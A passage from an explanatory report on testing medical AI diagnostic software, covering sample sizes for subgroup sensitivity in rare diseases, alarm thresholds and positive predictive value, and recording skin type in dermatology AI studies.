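The x in this formula must be the subgroup's share of the people with the disease. Walston and colleagues used its share of all patients, which gives the right answer only if the disease is equally common in every group. In the chest X-ray example, where S was 84%, the lower limit of 66% for women assumed they were 47% of the cases, the same as their share of all patients. If they made up only 25% of the cases, sensitivity for women could be as low as 36%. Anyone applying the formula to a published study needs the number of cases in each subgroup, which a table of patients by age and sex does not give.

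### From cases to patients

Walston and colleagues also worked out how large a tuberculosis study would have to be to estimate sensitivity separately for men and women. They assumed a sensitivity of 90% and wanted to know it to within 5 percentage points either way. A simple approximation gives the number of cases:

1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² = 138.3, or 139 after rounding up

If 10% of the patients have tuberculosis, 139 cases require about 1,390 patients. Walston and colleagues give 1,399, presumably because they rounded at a different step. The study needs that many of each sex, or about 2,800 people. Their example study had 553 men and 679 women. At 10% prevalence in both sexes, about 55 of the men and 68 of the women would have tuberculosis, fewer than half the cases needed in either group. By the same calculation, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined were probably too small.

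Testers who can accept less precision need far fewer cases. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* recommends aiming for an interval 10 or 20 points wide. The tuberculosis calculation uses a width of 10 points, but at 20 it would require 35 cases of each sex.

Suppose the disease affects one person in 10,000. The test still needs 139 cases, but finding them by enrolling every eligible patient who arrives (consecutive recruitment) would take about 1.4 million people. Separate estimates for men and women would take 2.8 million. A hospital network that saw 50,000 eligible patients a year would find five cases a year and take 28 years to reach 139. A study of 10,000 people would have a 37% chance of including nobody with the disease.

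The biliary atresia study was close to this situation. It recruited at 14 Texas hospitals for three years and found seven cases. At that rate, finding 139 cases would take about 60 years, and by then no hospital would be using the version of the software being tested.

### Setting a floor instead of comparing groups

The 139 cases give a reasonable estimate for one group, but they are too few to compare two groups. Suppose the software finds 90% of cases in one group and 85% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 680 cases in each group, which is usually impossible for a rare condition.

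A less demanding test checks only whether the subgroup's sensitivity is above a minimum that doctors consider acceptable. Testers choose this minimum beforehand, and the software passes if the lower limit of the confidence interval is above it. The number of cases needed depends mostly on the gap between the minimum and the sensitivity that testers expect. Shrestha and Dahal (2026), in *What FDA Reviewers Will Ask About Your Sensitivity/Specificity Sample Size*, calculated the numbers below using exact intervals and aiming for a 90% chance that sensitivity and specificity would both pass.

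| Expected sensitivity | Cases for a floor of 80% | Floor of 85% | Floor of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 179 | 595 | Impossible |
| 95% | 69 | 127 | 387 |
| 98% | 34 | 56 | 114 |

Software that is good enough can still fail if the study is too small. Suppose the study has 30 cases and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 80%. The software then has to find at least 29 of the cases. If its true sensitivity is 90%, it has only an 18% chance of doing so.

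The number of cases needed depends on the details of the plan almost as much as on the floor. *Clinical Validation of a Machine-Learned, Point-of-Care System* describes a test for coronary artery disease with the same 80% floor and 90% expected sensitivity, but its plan required only 131 cases. The investigators planned for a 90% chance of passing on sensitivity and the same on specificity, so the chance of passing on both was 81%. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program* concerns software that judges how deeply an early stomach cancer has grown. The minimum was 68 cancers confined to the stomach's inner lining, enough for the lower limit to reach 75% if the software found 85% of them. But even if the true sensitivity is 85%, the software will find fewer than 85% of the cancers nearly half the time, and so fail the test. The investigators eventually planned for 136 of these cancers,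 which raises the chance of passing to more than 80%.

The floor itself should come from what a missed case does to a patient. Vardanega, Bobrowska and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally acceptable criteria and required sample size for an accuracy study*, did this for a proposed blood test that would show whether a pregnant woman's fetus is likely to have sickle cell disease. Specialists told them that England could accept at most nine missed cases a year, which translated into a minimum sensitivity of 96%. For a floor F and an expected sensitivity E, their published case numbers follow from

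n = [1.645√(F(1 − F)) + 1.282√(E(1 − E))]² / (E − F)²

The 1.645 sets a 5% risk of passing an AI system that is only as good as the floor, and the 1.282 sets a 10% risk of failing one that is as good as expected.

If the blood test's expected sensitivity is 99%, the study needs 225 affected pregnancies. The disease affects 3.94% of eligible pregnancies, so the study must recruit 5,709 women to find that many. If the expected sensitivity is 96.5%, the study needs 12,448 affected pregnancies, which means recruiting 315,824 women. England has about 6,200 eligible pregnancies a year, so recruitment would take about 50 years.

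These figures are probably too low. The formula printed in the paper uses stricter error rates, because sensitivity and specificity both have to pass, but the published numbers match the looser rates above. The stricter rates would raise the number of cases needed from 225 to about 330.

The expected sensitivity should come from earlier data on the same version of the software, collected from other patients. A team that can find only 225 cases may be tempted to make its study look adequate by assuming a sensitivity of 99% in the plan. If the true figure is 97%, the study will probably fail and provide little information.

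### What to do when cases run short

#### Enrichment and selective checking

An enriched test set reduces the number of people without the disease that testers have to examine. In the example from Shrestha and Dahal, a study needs 179 people with the disease and 113 without. Allowing for 10% losses, testers would have to recruit 325 people if they enriched the set by collecting the two groups separately, and 1,326 if they recruited consecutive patients at 15% prevalence. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, consecutive recruitment would take almost 2 million people, while enrichment would still take 325. But the study still needs 179 people with the disease, and enrichment cannot make up the shortage if the cooperating hospitals have only 40 between them.

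A nested case-control study is a more careful form of enrichment. Investigators start with a defined group of patients, such as everyone scanned at ten hospitals over five years. They test the software on all the cases and a random sample of the others. Because they know what fraction they sampled, they can calculate positive predictive value for the whole group. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* reports that nested samples of patients with suspected leg clots gave accuracy estimates close to those from the full group. Ordinary case-control studies, which take cases and controls from different places, are often biased.

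This design mainly reduces the cost of running the test. With AI software, running the test on stored scans is cheap, but confirming the diagnoses is expensive. A two-phase study reduces the cost of confirmation because investigators run the software on everyone, then confirm the diagnosis only for the patients it flags and a random sample of the rest.

Two-phase studies work badly for very rare diseases. Suppose the software examines 100,000 people and flags 2,000, nine of whom have the disease. Investigators then check 1,000 of the 98,000 people it did not flag. If they find one missed case, it stands for 98, and the estimated sensitivity is 9 out of 107, or 8%. If they find none, the estimate is 100%, but by the rule of three there could still be up to 294 missed cases. Linking these people's records to a disease registry would be far more informative than checking another 1,000 of them.

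#### Pooling studies

Twenty hospitals with three cases each have 60 in total, enough for a useful estimate if they all tested in the same way. Pooling the results also assumes that the software performs about equally well at every hospital. If it finds every case at 19 hospitals but misses all three at the other, the pooled sensitivity is still 95%.

The same patients can also appear in more than one study in a review. In the review by Hari Gopal and colleagues, two of the five blood-test studies covered babies born in Utah, one from 2005 to 2013 and the other from 2005 to 2019. Some babies with biliary atresia may be in both, so the review may have had fewer separate cases than it appeared to.

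#### Borrowing strength between subgroups

A hierarchical model estimates each subgroup's sensitivity using data from all the subgroups. It pulls each estimate towards the overall average, and pulls those for small subgroups further because their data are less reliable. Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage. *Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes this approach for models that predict health conditions.

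In a simplified, invented example, the software found 252 of 280 cases, or 90%. Suppose the model weights this average as if each subgroup had 40 extra cases, 36 found and 4 missed.

| Subgroup | Cases | Found | Sensitivity from its own cases | After borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 184 | 92% | 91.7% |
| B | 60 | 53 | 88% | 89% |
| C | 10 | 10 | 100% | 92% |
| D | 10 | 5 | 50% | 82% |

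For subgroup D, the calculation is (5 + 36)/(10 + 40) = 82%. A full model would estimate the average's weight from the data, and would lower that weight if the subgroups' results differed more than chance would explain.

The result for C is clearly an improvement, because ten cases can't prove a sensitivity of 100%. The result for D is worrying, because if the software's true sensitivity for D were 90%, it would find five or fewer of ten cases only about once in 600 tests. Something is probably wrong with how it handles these patients, and reporting only the 82% would hide the problem.

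*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports considerably more accurate estimates than those from analyzing each subgroup separately, even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. That is good evidence for using these models, but a method can be more accurate for most groups and still be badly wrong about one that differs from the rest. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists borrowing "without erasing rare groups" among the field's open problems. For now, testers should publish the raw counts beside the model's estimates and investigate any subgroup where they differ widely. They should also avoid borrowing between subgroups when there is a medical reason to expect a difference, such as between fractures with and without a visible gap in the bone.

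#### Saying that the data cannot tell

Even then, a test may have too few cases. If the software finds all of 12 melanomas in darker skin, the lower limit of the confidence interval is still only 76%. If it finds four of five cases of a rarer condition, the interval runs from 38% to 96%. The honest report is then something like "the software found four of five cases, which is too few to show whether it is safe for these patients". "No significant difference between groups" would also be true, but many readers would take it to mean that the groups had similar results. The manufacturer can exclude these patients from the intended use or collect more cases after release.

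### Repeated images, many subgroups and intersections

All these calculations assume that each case is independent of the others. Ten photographs of one patient's mole are not ten independent cases, because software that misses the mole in one photograph will probably miss it in the next. A common correction divides the number of images by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of images per patient and ρ measures how alike the results are within a patient, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose a test has 500 images from 50 patients, and ρ is 0.5. The correction is 5.5, so the images are worth about 91 independent cases. If the software finds 90% of them, the interval is 82% to 95%. Treating all 500 as separate would give 87% to 92%.

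Testers can avoid the problem by counting patients instead of images, but they then have to define when a patient counts as found. If one flagged image out of ten is enough, a program that flags 30% of images at random will "find" 97% of patients. Testers can also keep counting images and calculate the confidence interval by bootstrap, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data. They have to sample whole patients, not individual images.

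Testing many subgroups creates a different problem, because some may look bad by chance. With 20 separate subgroups of 50 cases each and a true sensitivity of 90% in all of them, there is a 70% chance that at least one will have a measured sensitivity of 82% or less. If testers also check each subgroup for a difference at the 5% level, they have about a 64% chance of at least one false finding.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an analysis in which researchers applied this correction, gave a Wilson interval for each subgroup, and compared each subgroup with everyone outside it. That comparison is better than one with the overall average, which includes the subgroup itself. But the Bonferroni correction makes real differences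 harder to detect. With 20 comparisons, detecting a drop from 90% to 85% requires about 1,300 cases per group instead of 680.

For rare conditions, that trade-off is often a bad one, since a missed safety problem can be worse than a false lead. A sensible compromise is to choose a few subgroups in advance, on medical grounds, and apply the correction only to those. Testers can search the other subgroups more freely, as long as they treat anything they find as a suspicion to check on new patients.

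Combining traits quickly reduces the number of cases in each group. Two sexes, four age bands, three groups of skin types and five body sites make 120 combinations, so 600 melanomas would average five per combination. In simulations in *KAISEN* (2026), a test for a 5-point gap in sensitivity had a 73% chance of detecting it with 8,000 patients per group and 88% with 12,000. None of the 78 subgroups in the paper's benchmark had 8,000 patients. The median size was 308, and the smallest subgroup, Black patients without insurance, had 30. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which compares two kinds of prediction model, 57 of 156 subgroups were large enough for the planned analysis. In its simulations, the usual approximate statistics were unreliable in small subgroups and became more accurate at around 200 patients.

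*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* points out that researchers often drop the smallest subgroups or merge them into an "other" category. A merged category can contain one group for which the software works well and another for which it fails. A regression model can do better by estimating the effect of each trait from everyone who has it. For example, it can predict the software's sensitivity for dark-skinned patients with melanoma on the sole of the foot from results for other dark-skinned patients and for other melanomas on the sole. This works if the two effects add up. If the software fails only when both traits occur together, the prediction will be too high, and researchers can discover this only by collecting data from more patients with both.

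## Setting the alarm threshold when the disease is rare

Even when there are enough cases to measure sensitivity, someone still has to choose the alarm threshold. When a disease is rare, that choice largely determines how many healthy people the software flags for each true case it finds.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a share p of N people have the disease. If Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity, the software flags Se × p × N people with the disease and (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) × N people without it. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

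PPV = Se·p / [Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)]

In a set of 1,000 diseased and 100,000 healthy images, software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises 900 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so its PPV is 8.3%. Increasing specificity to 99% cuts the false alarms to 1,000 and raises PPV to 47%. Increasing sensitivity to 100% while specificity stays at 90% raises PPV to only 9.1%.

*Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) evaluated software that looked for bleeding on 61,704 consecutive head CT scans from a practice whose radiologists read scans remotely. A bleed was present on 2.7% of the scans. The software had a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1%, but its PPV was 21.1%, so about four in five alarms were false. Its overall accuracy was 91.7%, lower than the 97.3% that a program would have achieved by never raising an alarm.

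### Correcting results from enriched test sets

PPV can look far better on an enriched test set than in a clinic. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) describes software that predicts whether a brain tumour would light up on a scan if the patient received contrast dye. In the test, 89.4% of patients had such a tumour. Sensitivity was 91.5% and specificity 74.4%, which give a PPV of about 97% and a negative predictive value of about 51%.

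| Share of patients with an enhancing tumour | PPV | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 89.4% (test set) | 96.8% | 51.0% |
| 50% | 78.1% | 89.8% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 98.8% |

Testers can either put the real prevalence into the formula or weight the patients. Each patient with the disease gets a weight equal to the real prevalence divided by the test prevalence, and each patient without it gets a weight equal to (1 − real prevalence) divided by (1 − test prevalence). Converting this test to 10% prevalence gives each patient with an enhancing tumour a weight of 0.11 and each of the others a weight of 8.5.

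Those large weights expose a weakness of test sets enriched for disease, which can easily have too few healthy people. In this one, only 117 of the 1,109 patients had no enhancing tumour, and about 30 of them triggered false alarms. The 95% interval for specificity therefore runs from about 66% to 81%. That range alone puts the PPV at 10% prevalence anywhere from 23% to 35%.

Reweighting also does not correct spectrum bias. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports that the PPV of software recommending needle biopsies would fall from about 95% at 70% prevalence to 29% at 5% prevalence, but notes that this calculation does not show how the software would perform on a different mix of cases.

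Prevalence also changes what a score means. Suppose developers train software on equal numbers of diseased and healthy images, and its scores are accurate for that mix, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of disease. In a clinic with 100 healthy images for each diseased one, the odds for the same image are 9 to 100, a probability of 8.3%.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of these shifts on 30 medical imaging tasks. They trained a network for each task and tested it on image sets with class ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. As the imbalance grew, the predicted probabilities became less accurate, and thresholds tuned on balanced data no longer gave the best results. Of 53 publications that used the same data, only one mentioned recalibration.

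The remedy starts with an estimate of the local prevalence, for example from medical records. Developers use it to recalibrate the scores, choose the threshold that minimizes the average harm from errors at that prevalence, and check the result on local patients. When every error counted equally, recalibration reduced this harm by an average of 25%. The adjustment needs no newly labelled images, but it assumes that the disease looks the same in both places. The experiments also covered imbalances only up to 10 to 1, and most rare conditions are far more imbalanced than that.

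### RARE25: early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower gullet that follows years of acid reflux and raises the risk of cancer. Doctors regularly use a camera to check patients for neoplasia, meaning early cancer or the abnormal growth that precedes it. Well under 1% of patients develop cancer each year. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on RARE25, a competition to detect neoplasia in single images that eleven teams from seven countries completed.

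The teams received 2,937 training images without neoplasia and 158 with it, from two Dutch hospitals. The hidden test set came from 12 centres and had 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it, a ratio of about 7 to 1. To imitate how rare neoplasia is in practice, the organisers kept all the test images without it and drew about 232 with it at random, for a ratio of 100 to 1. They did this 1,000 times, each time calculating the positive predictive value (PPV) at the threshold where a system caught 90% of the neoplasia images. A team's score was the median of its 1,000 PPVs.

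| Measure | Resampled to 100 to 1 | Full test set |
|---|---|---|
| PPV at 90% sensitivity | 3.5% (IMSY) | 32.0% (IMSY) |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.532 (UT) | 0.822 (IMSY) |

IMSY, a team from the German Cancer Research Center, won with a combination of 40 models. Its AUC on the full test set was high, at 0.920, but at 100 to 1 it raised about 28 false alarms for each real one. Every other team also had a PPV below 4%. Working backwards from the 32.0% gives IMSY a specificity of about 73% at this threshold. PPV at a fixed sensitivity is more useful than AUC because it shows what share of alarms would be real if doctors insisted on finding 90% of the neoplasia.

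On the full test set, IMSY's PPV was 52% higher than the fifth-placed team's, which was 50% higher than the tenth's. The tenth team's PPV was therefore about 14%, compared with 12% for flagging images at random. The order at the top is less certain, since IMSY came first in 60% of the draws and UT, from the University of Tokyo, in 30%.

Some teams had expected much better results. AJLG_ETRI, a South Korean team, measured a PPV of 25% on held-back training images, which had about 19 healthy examples for each neoplasia. At 100 to 1, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 6%, so the lower prevalence explains most of the drop to below 4%. The move to new hospitals probably explains some of the rest, though an estimate from 158 neoplasia images is also unstable.

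#### Images and patients

The organisers resampled images rather than patients, which tends to make confidence intervals too narrow when patients contribute several images each. The competition's data page, TUE-VCA's *Data Splits and Acquisition Details*, calls the images "cases" and does not give the number of patients, so readers cannot correct for this.

The resampling affects the intervals in two other ways. Every draw contained the same healthy images, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the false alarm rate in healthy patients, which largely determines PPV. But each draw used only about 232 of the 3,232 neoplasia images, which makes the intervals wider than the full data would justify. The net effect is unclear. A better method would draw whole patients, with and without neoplasia, and then reweight them to 100 to 1.

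Counting false alarms per image also hides how many healthy patients receive one. If a healthy patient's examination produced ten images and the errors were independent, a specificity of 73% would give that patient about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. The real chance is lower because the images resemble each other, but it is probably still well above the 27% for a single image.

The competition also set each threshold using the correct answers for the test images. A hospital has to set the threshold before it sees new cases, and may then catch 80% of them instead of 90%.

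### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

A PPV of 3.5% is not necessarily too low. It depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with the good of finding a case. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, use a standard result from decision theory. If the score is an accurate probability, the best threshold t satisfies

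t / (1 − t) = harm of a false alarm / benefit of a true alarm

UK and US lung screening programmes offer a CT scan to people with a 1.5% risk of lung cancer. That threshold implies that scanning one person who will develop the disease is worth about 66 unnecessary scans.

By the same reasoning, the RARE25 winner would be useful only if finding one neoplasia is worth more than about 28 false alarms. Among 10,000 healthy images and 100 with neoplasia, it would raise 90 true alarms and about 2,480 false ones. If each find is worth 66 false alarms, the false alarms cancel out the benefit of about 38 finds, leaving a net benefit of about 52 finds. If each is worth only 20, the false alarms outweigh all 90 finds. This calculation overstates the software's benefit because it counts all 90 finds, many of which doctors would make without it.

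Some common rules for choosing thresholds also contain an implicit exchange rate between missed cases and false alarms. The Youden index, for example, is used to choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This treats one missed case as equal to as many false alarms as there are healthy people per case. For a disease affecting one person in 10,000, that is about 10,000 false alarms, a rate few clinics would knowingly accept.

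### Changing only the thresholds on chest X-rays

*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. The researchers trained models on two chest X-ray collections, VinDr-CXR and MIMIC-CXR, and measured how often the models missed rare findings. The usual thresholds maximized the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV and is low if either is low. The researchers then kept one model's scores unchanged and set new thresholds for the rare findings only, choosing those that gave the highest sensitivity in the worst-off subgroup while ensuring that at least 5% or 10% of alarms for each finding were real.

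| Collection | Thresholds | False-negative rate, rare findings | Rare-finding alarms per 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | F1 | 0.471 | 4.9 |
| | At least 10% of alarms real | 0.313 | 18.2 |
| | At least 5% real | 0.269 | 38.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | F1 | 0.866 | 6.4 |
| | At least 10% real | 0.811 | 7.1 |
| | At least 5% real | 0.741 | 19.3 |

On VinDr-CXR, the 10% rule achieved over three-quarters of the 5% rule's reduction in the false-negative rate, with about two-fifths of the extra alarms. Moving from the 10% rule to the 5% rule more than doubled the alarms and lowered the false-negative rate by only 4.4 percentage points. Many departments would reasonably choose the 10% rule.

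The model still missed about three-quarters of rare findings on MIMIC-CXR at the lowest thresholds. Its average precision for these findings was 0.067, compared with 0.558 on VinDr-CXR, so it ranked many X-rays with a rare finding below X-rays without one, which no threshold can fix. Still, the 10% rule lowered the false-negative rate by 5.5 points while adding less than one alarm per 100 studies, which seems worthwhile.

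The 5% rule also lowered false-negative rates in the worst-off subgroups. On VinDr-CXR, the highest rate in either sex fell from 0.507 to 0.157, and the highest in any age group fell from 0.633 to 0.133. On MIMIC-CXR, the equivalent rates fell from 0.912 to 0.795 by sex, 0.983 to 0.873 by age, 0.945 to 0.880 by race and 0.902 to 0.819 by insurance. The worst VinDr-CXR subgroups ended up with lower rates than the collection's overall 0.269, probably because sex was recorded for only 49% of its test images and age for only 31%, so the subgroup results cover fewer patients.

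The VinDr-CXR results are also imprecise because the test set had only 56 positive cases across five rare findings, with between 3 and 19 for each. The published rates are consistent with an average that weights each finding equally. If so, one more correctly read X-ray of atelectasis (partial lung collapse), which had three cases, would have lowered the overall rate by 6.7 points, a third of the improvement. When the researchers compared the two sets of thresholds on the same resampled images, the 95% interval for the improvement ran from 4 to 35 points. Lower thresholds clearly helped, but these data are not enough to determine by how much, or whether they helped for atelectasis.

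### One threshold or several

#### Different findings and machines

Separate thresholds are most justified for different findings, because missing some does more harm than missing others. A missed pneumothorax can kill within hours, while a missed calcification often makes little difference. *Doctor's Orders* found that the best threshold varied markedly between chest X-ray findings, and it recommends higher thresholds for confirming a likely diagnosis than for screening.

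Scores can also depend on the machine. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran commercial software on 22,673 Swiss mammograms, which included 130 cancers. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. They used the Youden index to choose one threshold for all the machines, then one for each manufacturer.

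| Machine | Sensitivity, one threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold | Flagged, one threshold | Flagged, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% | 87.8% | 23.5% | 12.9% |
| Philips | 65.7% | 77.1% | 5.0% | 8.4% |
| GE | 90.5% | 90.5% | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| All | 83.8% | 85.4% | 18.6% | 12.7% |

With separate thresholds, the software found four more cancers on the Philips machines and two fewer on the Siemens machines, while flagging about a third fewer women overall. The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. Even with a separate threshold for the Philips machines, the software missed 8 of their 35 cancers, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the software.

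The main argument against separate thresholds is that each needs its own cases. Suppose testers have 20 cases of a rare finding and set the threshold just low enough to catch 18 of them. The threshold's sensitivity on new patients will average 86%, but could easily be anywhere from 68% to 97%. With three cases, the threshold is little more than a guess. It is then safer to borrow a threshold from a similar finding, or to set one by the number of alarms staff can handle.

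#### Different patient groups

Separate thresholds for patient groups are more controversial. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes models with similar AUCs across racial groups. The researchers set one threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% overall. For the label "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, Black patients' rate was 5 percentage points higher than the overall rate. A false positive for this label means the model called an abnormal X-ray normal, so Black patients were more likely to go undiagnosed. Because the models ranked X-rays about equally well in each group, a different threshold for Black patients could reduce the gap.

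However, the formula for the best threshold does not include the patient's group. If the scores are accurate probabilities and alarms do the same good and harm for everyone, everyone should have the same threshold. When scores are wrong for one group, correcting them is usually better than moving the threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues built a diabetes model that underestimated risk in Asian and Black people when it left out ethnicity. Adding ethnicity benefited Asian people by the equivalent of preventing about 32 cases per 10,000.

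Correcting scores this way still treats people differently by ethnicity. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that treating people differently based on a protected characteristic needs an explicit and convincing justification. A measured difference in risk can provide one, but a crude racial category can also stand in for things that doctors could record directly. Equal miss rates are a poor goal in themselves, because a hospital could achieve them by missing more disease in the group that currently does better.

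The argument changes when there are too few scans or staff for everyone above the best threshold. In their lung cancer example, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found that the model would select 4.8% of people for a scan. They then considered a limit of 3%. In this example, among the most efficient choices, favouring the most deprived fifth of people could improve that group's outcome by up to 4.2 units per 10,000 people, with only a small loss, at most 0.8 units, to the population as a whole. One unit is the difference between a person with untreated disease and one without it.

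Testers should compare subgroups at whatever thresholds a hospital chooses. *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis* reports that at some thresholds a model's results varied less between groups than doctors' results did, and at others they varied more.

### Who should decide the alarm load

The threshold determines how much extra work the staff have. If a department read 200 head scans a day with the teleradiology software, the software would raise about 19 alarms, four of them correct, and miss one or two bleeds. In the teleradiology practice, scans without a bleed took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read if the software had flagged them and 8 minutes 38 seconds if it had not. Over 4,464 false alarms, the difference adds up to about 77 hours. Some of the flagged scans may have been harder to read, so the alarms did not necessarily cause all of the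 delay.

False alarms can also make staff distrust the real ones. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who had access to the software. Only 12 said false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 said the time spent on them outweighed the benefits. Just two trusted the software when it contradicted their own first impression. This is worrying because an alarm can prevent a missed bleed only when the radiologist initially thinks the scan is normal. Radiologists may still recheck a scan after an alarm they don't trust, but a survey cannot measure this.

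*Fairness and randomness in decision-making* describes one alternative, which is to show doctors the score and let them decide. This works only if a score means the same thing for every patient. In the Swiss mammograms, a score of 20 was unremarkable for a Siemens machine but unusually high for a Philips one.

Developers often choose the threshold, and their choice may not suit the hospital. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, software at the developer's recommended threshold detected cancer in 282 of the 318 breasts that had it. At that threshold, the software raised fewer false alarms than radiologists did. Lowering the threshold until its specificity matched theirs raised the number of cancers detected to 293.

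Pham and colleagues rightly call the threshold a "clinical policy choice". The manufacturer should publish sensitivity and the expected number of alarms at several thresholds. The doctors who will act on the alarms should then choose a threshold with the hospital, which knows how many alarms its staff can check. Patients should have a say in how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case, since they bear the consequences of both.

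The hospital can check the alarm load locally, but not the sensitivity. In the UK breast-screening study described earlier, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each centre to choose a threshold that suited that centre's usual recall rate. For a condition affecting one person in 10,000, the same number of patients would give a good estimate of the alarm load but would include, on average, one person with the disease. Evidence on sensitivity would still have to come from cases pooled across many hospitals.

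## Testing across skin types

Pooled cases for a skin-cancer test have to cover the full range of skin colour, which is difficult because melanoma is much less common in dark skin. Cases in dark skin still matter because, according to Healio's *Dermatologists must be 'actively involved' in AI development to reduce disparities* (2025), doctors often diagnose melanoma later in people with darker skin, and fewer of these patients survive.

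### How skin colour affects the measurement

Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs light, especially blue and ultraviolet light. In a photograph of dark skin, a brown or black mole stands out less from the surrounding skin, and redness can be hard to see. A model trained on images of pale skin may depend on contrasts that are much weaker in dark skin.

Some devices use spectroscopy instead of photographs. They shine light into the skin and measure how much returns at each wavelength. Melanin could affect these readings too, because it absorbs some of the light that would otherwise reach deeper cells. But DermaSensor, which makes one such device, states in its *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025) that melanin does not affect its method. Settling the question requires results from enough patients with dark skin.

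Skin colour also affects the reference standard. Dermatologists are less accurate at diagnosing melanoma in dark skin, so testers should rely on biopsies instead of expert opinion. But doctors biopsy only the lesions they find suspicious, so a melanoma that every doctor overlooks never enters the test set. This probably happens more often in dark skin.

### Recording skin type

Most studies use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (always burns, never tans) to type VI (never burns). The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in the 1970s to help choose doses of ultraviolet treatment. It describes how skin reacts to the sun, which is only loosely related to skin colour. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that other researchers have questioned whether the scale is valid and repeatable enough for checking AI systems.

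The Fitzpatrick scale originally covered only white skin, and dermatologists added types V and VI later. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting criticism that the scale makes finer distinctions among light skin tones than dark ones. Researchers often make this worse by merging the six types into two or three groups.

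Merging skin-tone groups can hide differences in how well a model works for each. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) evaluated the same three models with three skin-tone groups and then with six. The gap in sensitivity between the best and worst groups was 10 to 26 percentage points with three groups and 20 to 35 with six. Part of this increase is expected, because merging averages out differences and smaller groups vary more by chance. But the merged figure does not show the model's sensitivity for patients in the worst of the six groups.

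One of the two main alternatives is the Monk scale, a set of ten shades from very light to very dark that the sociologist Ellis Monk developed and Google released in 2022. An observer picks the closest match. The scale records colour directly and has more shades for dark skin, though the choice still depends on the lighting and the observer.

The other alternative is to measure colour with a handheld instrument, usually on skin that gets little sun, such as the inner arm. The instrument gives a lightness value L\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and a value b\*, which is higher for yellower skin. Researchers combine them into the individual typology angle:

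ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

Skin with L\* = 65 and b\* = 18 has an individual typology angle of about 40°, which is classed as intermediate. At L\* = 40 and b\* = 15, the angle is about −34°, which is classed as dark. Measuring with an instrument avoids disagreement between observers, but the patient has to be present. If the angle is estimated later from a photograph, lighting can affect the result.

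New studies would ideally record both the Fitzpatrick type, for comparison with older work, and a Monk shade or an instrument reading. Many studies currently record none of these. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* cites an evaluation of skin-image datasets in which only 2.1% of images had a skin-type label.

Recording skin type is also not enough if studies don't report results by it. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 reviews of AI for skin cancer. In one review, 22 studies drew at least 10% of their training data from people with skin of colour, but none reported results by Fitzpatrick type. In another, only one of 114 studies reported performance across all the Fitzpatrick types.

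### Does the gap persist?

In 2022, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues published Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. Fitzpatrick skin types I–II, III–IV and V–VI have similar numbers of images and a broadly similar mix of diagnoses. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, they found that AI systems performed worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases, and that further training on diverse images narrowed the gap.

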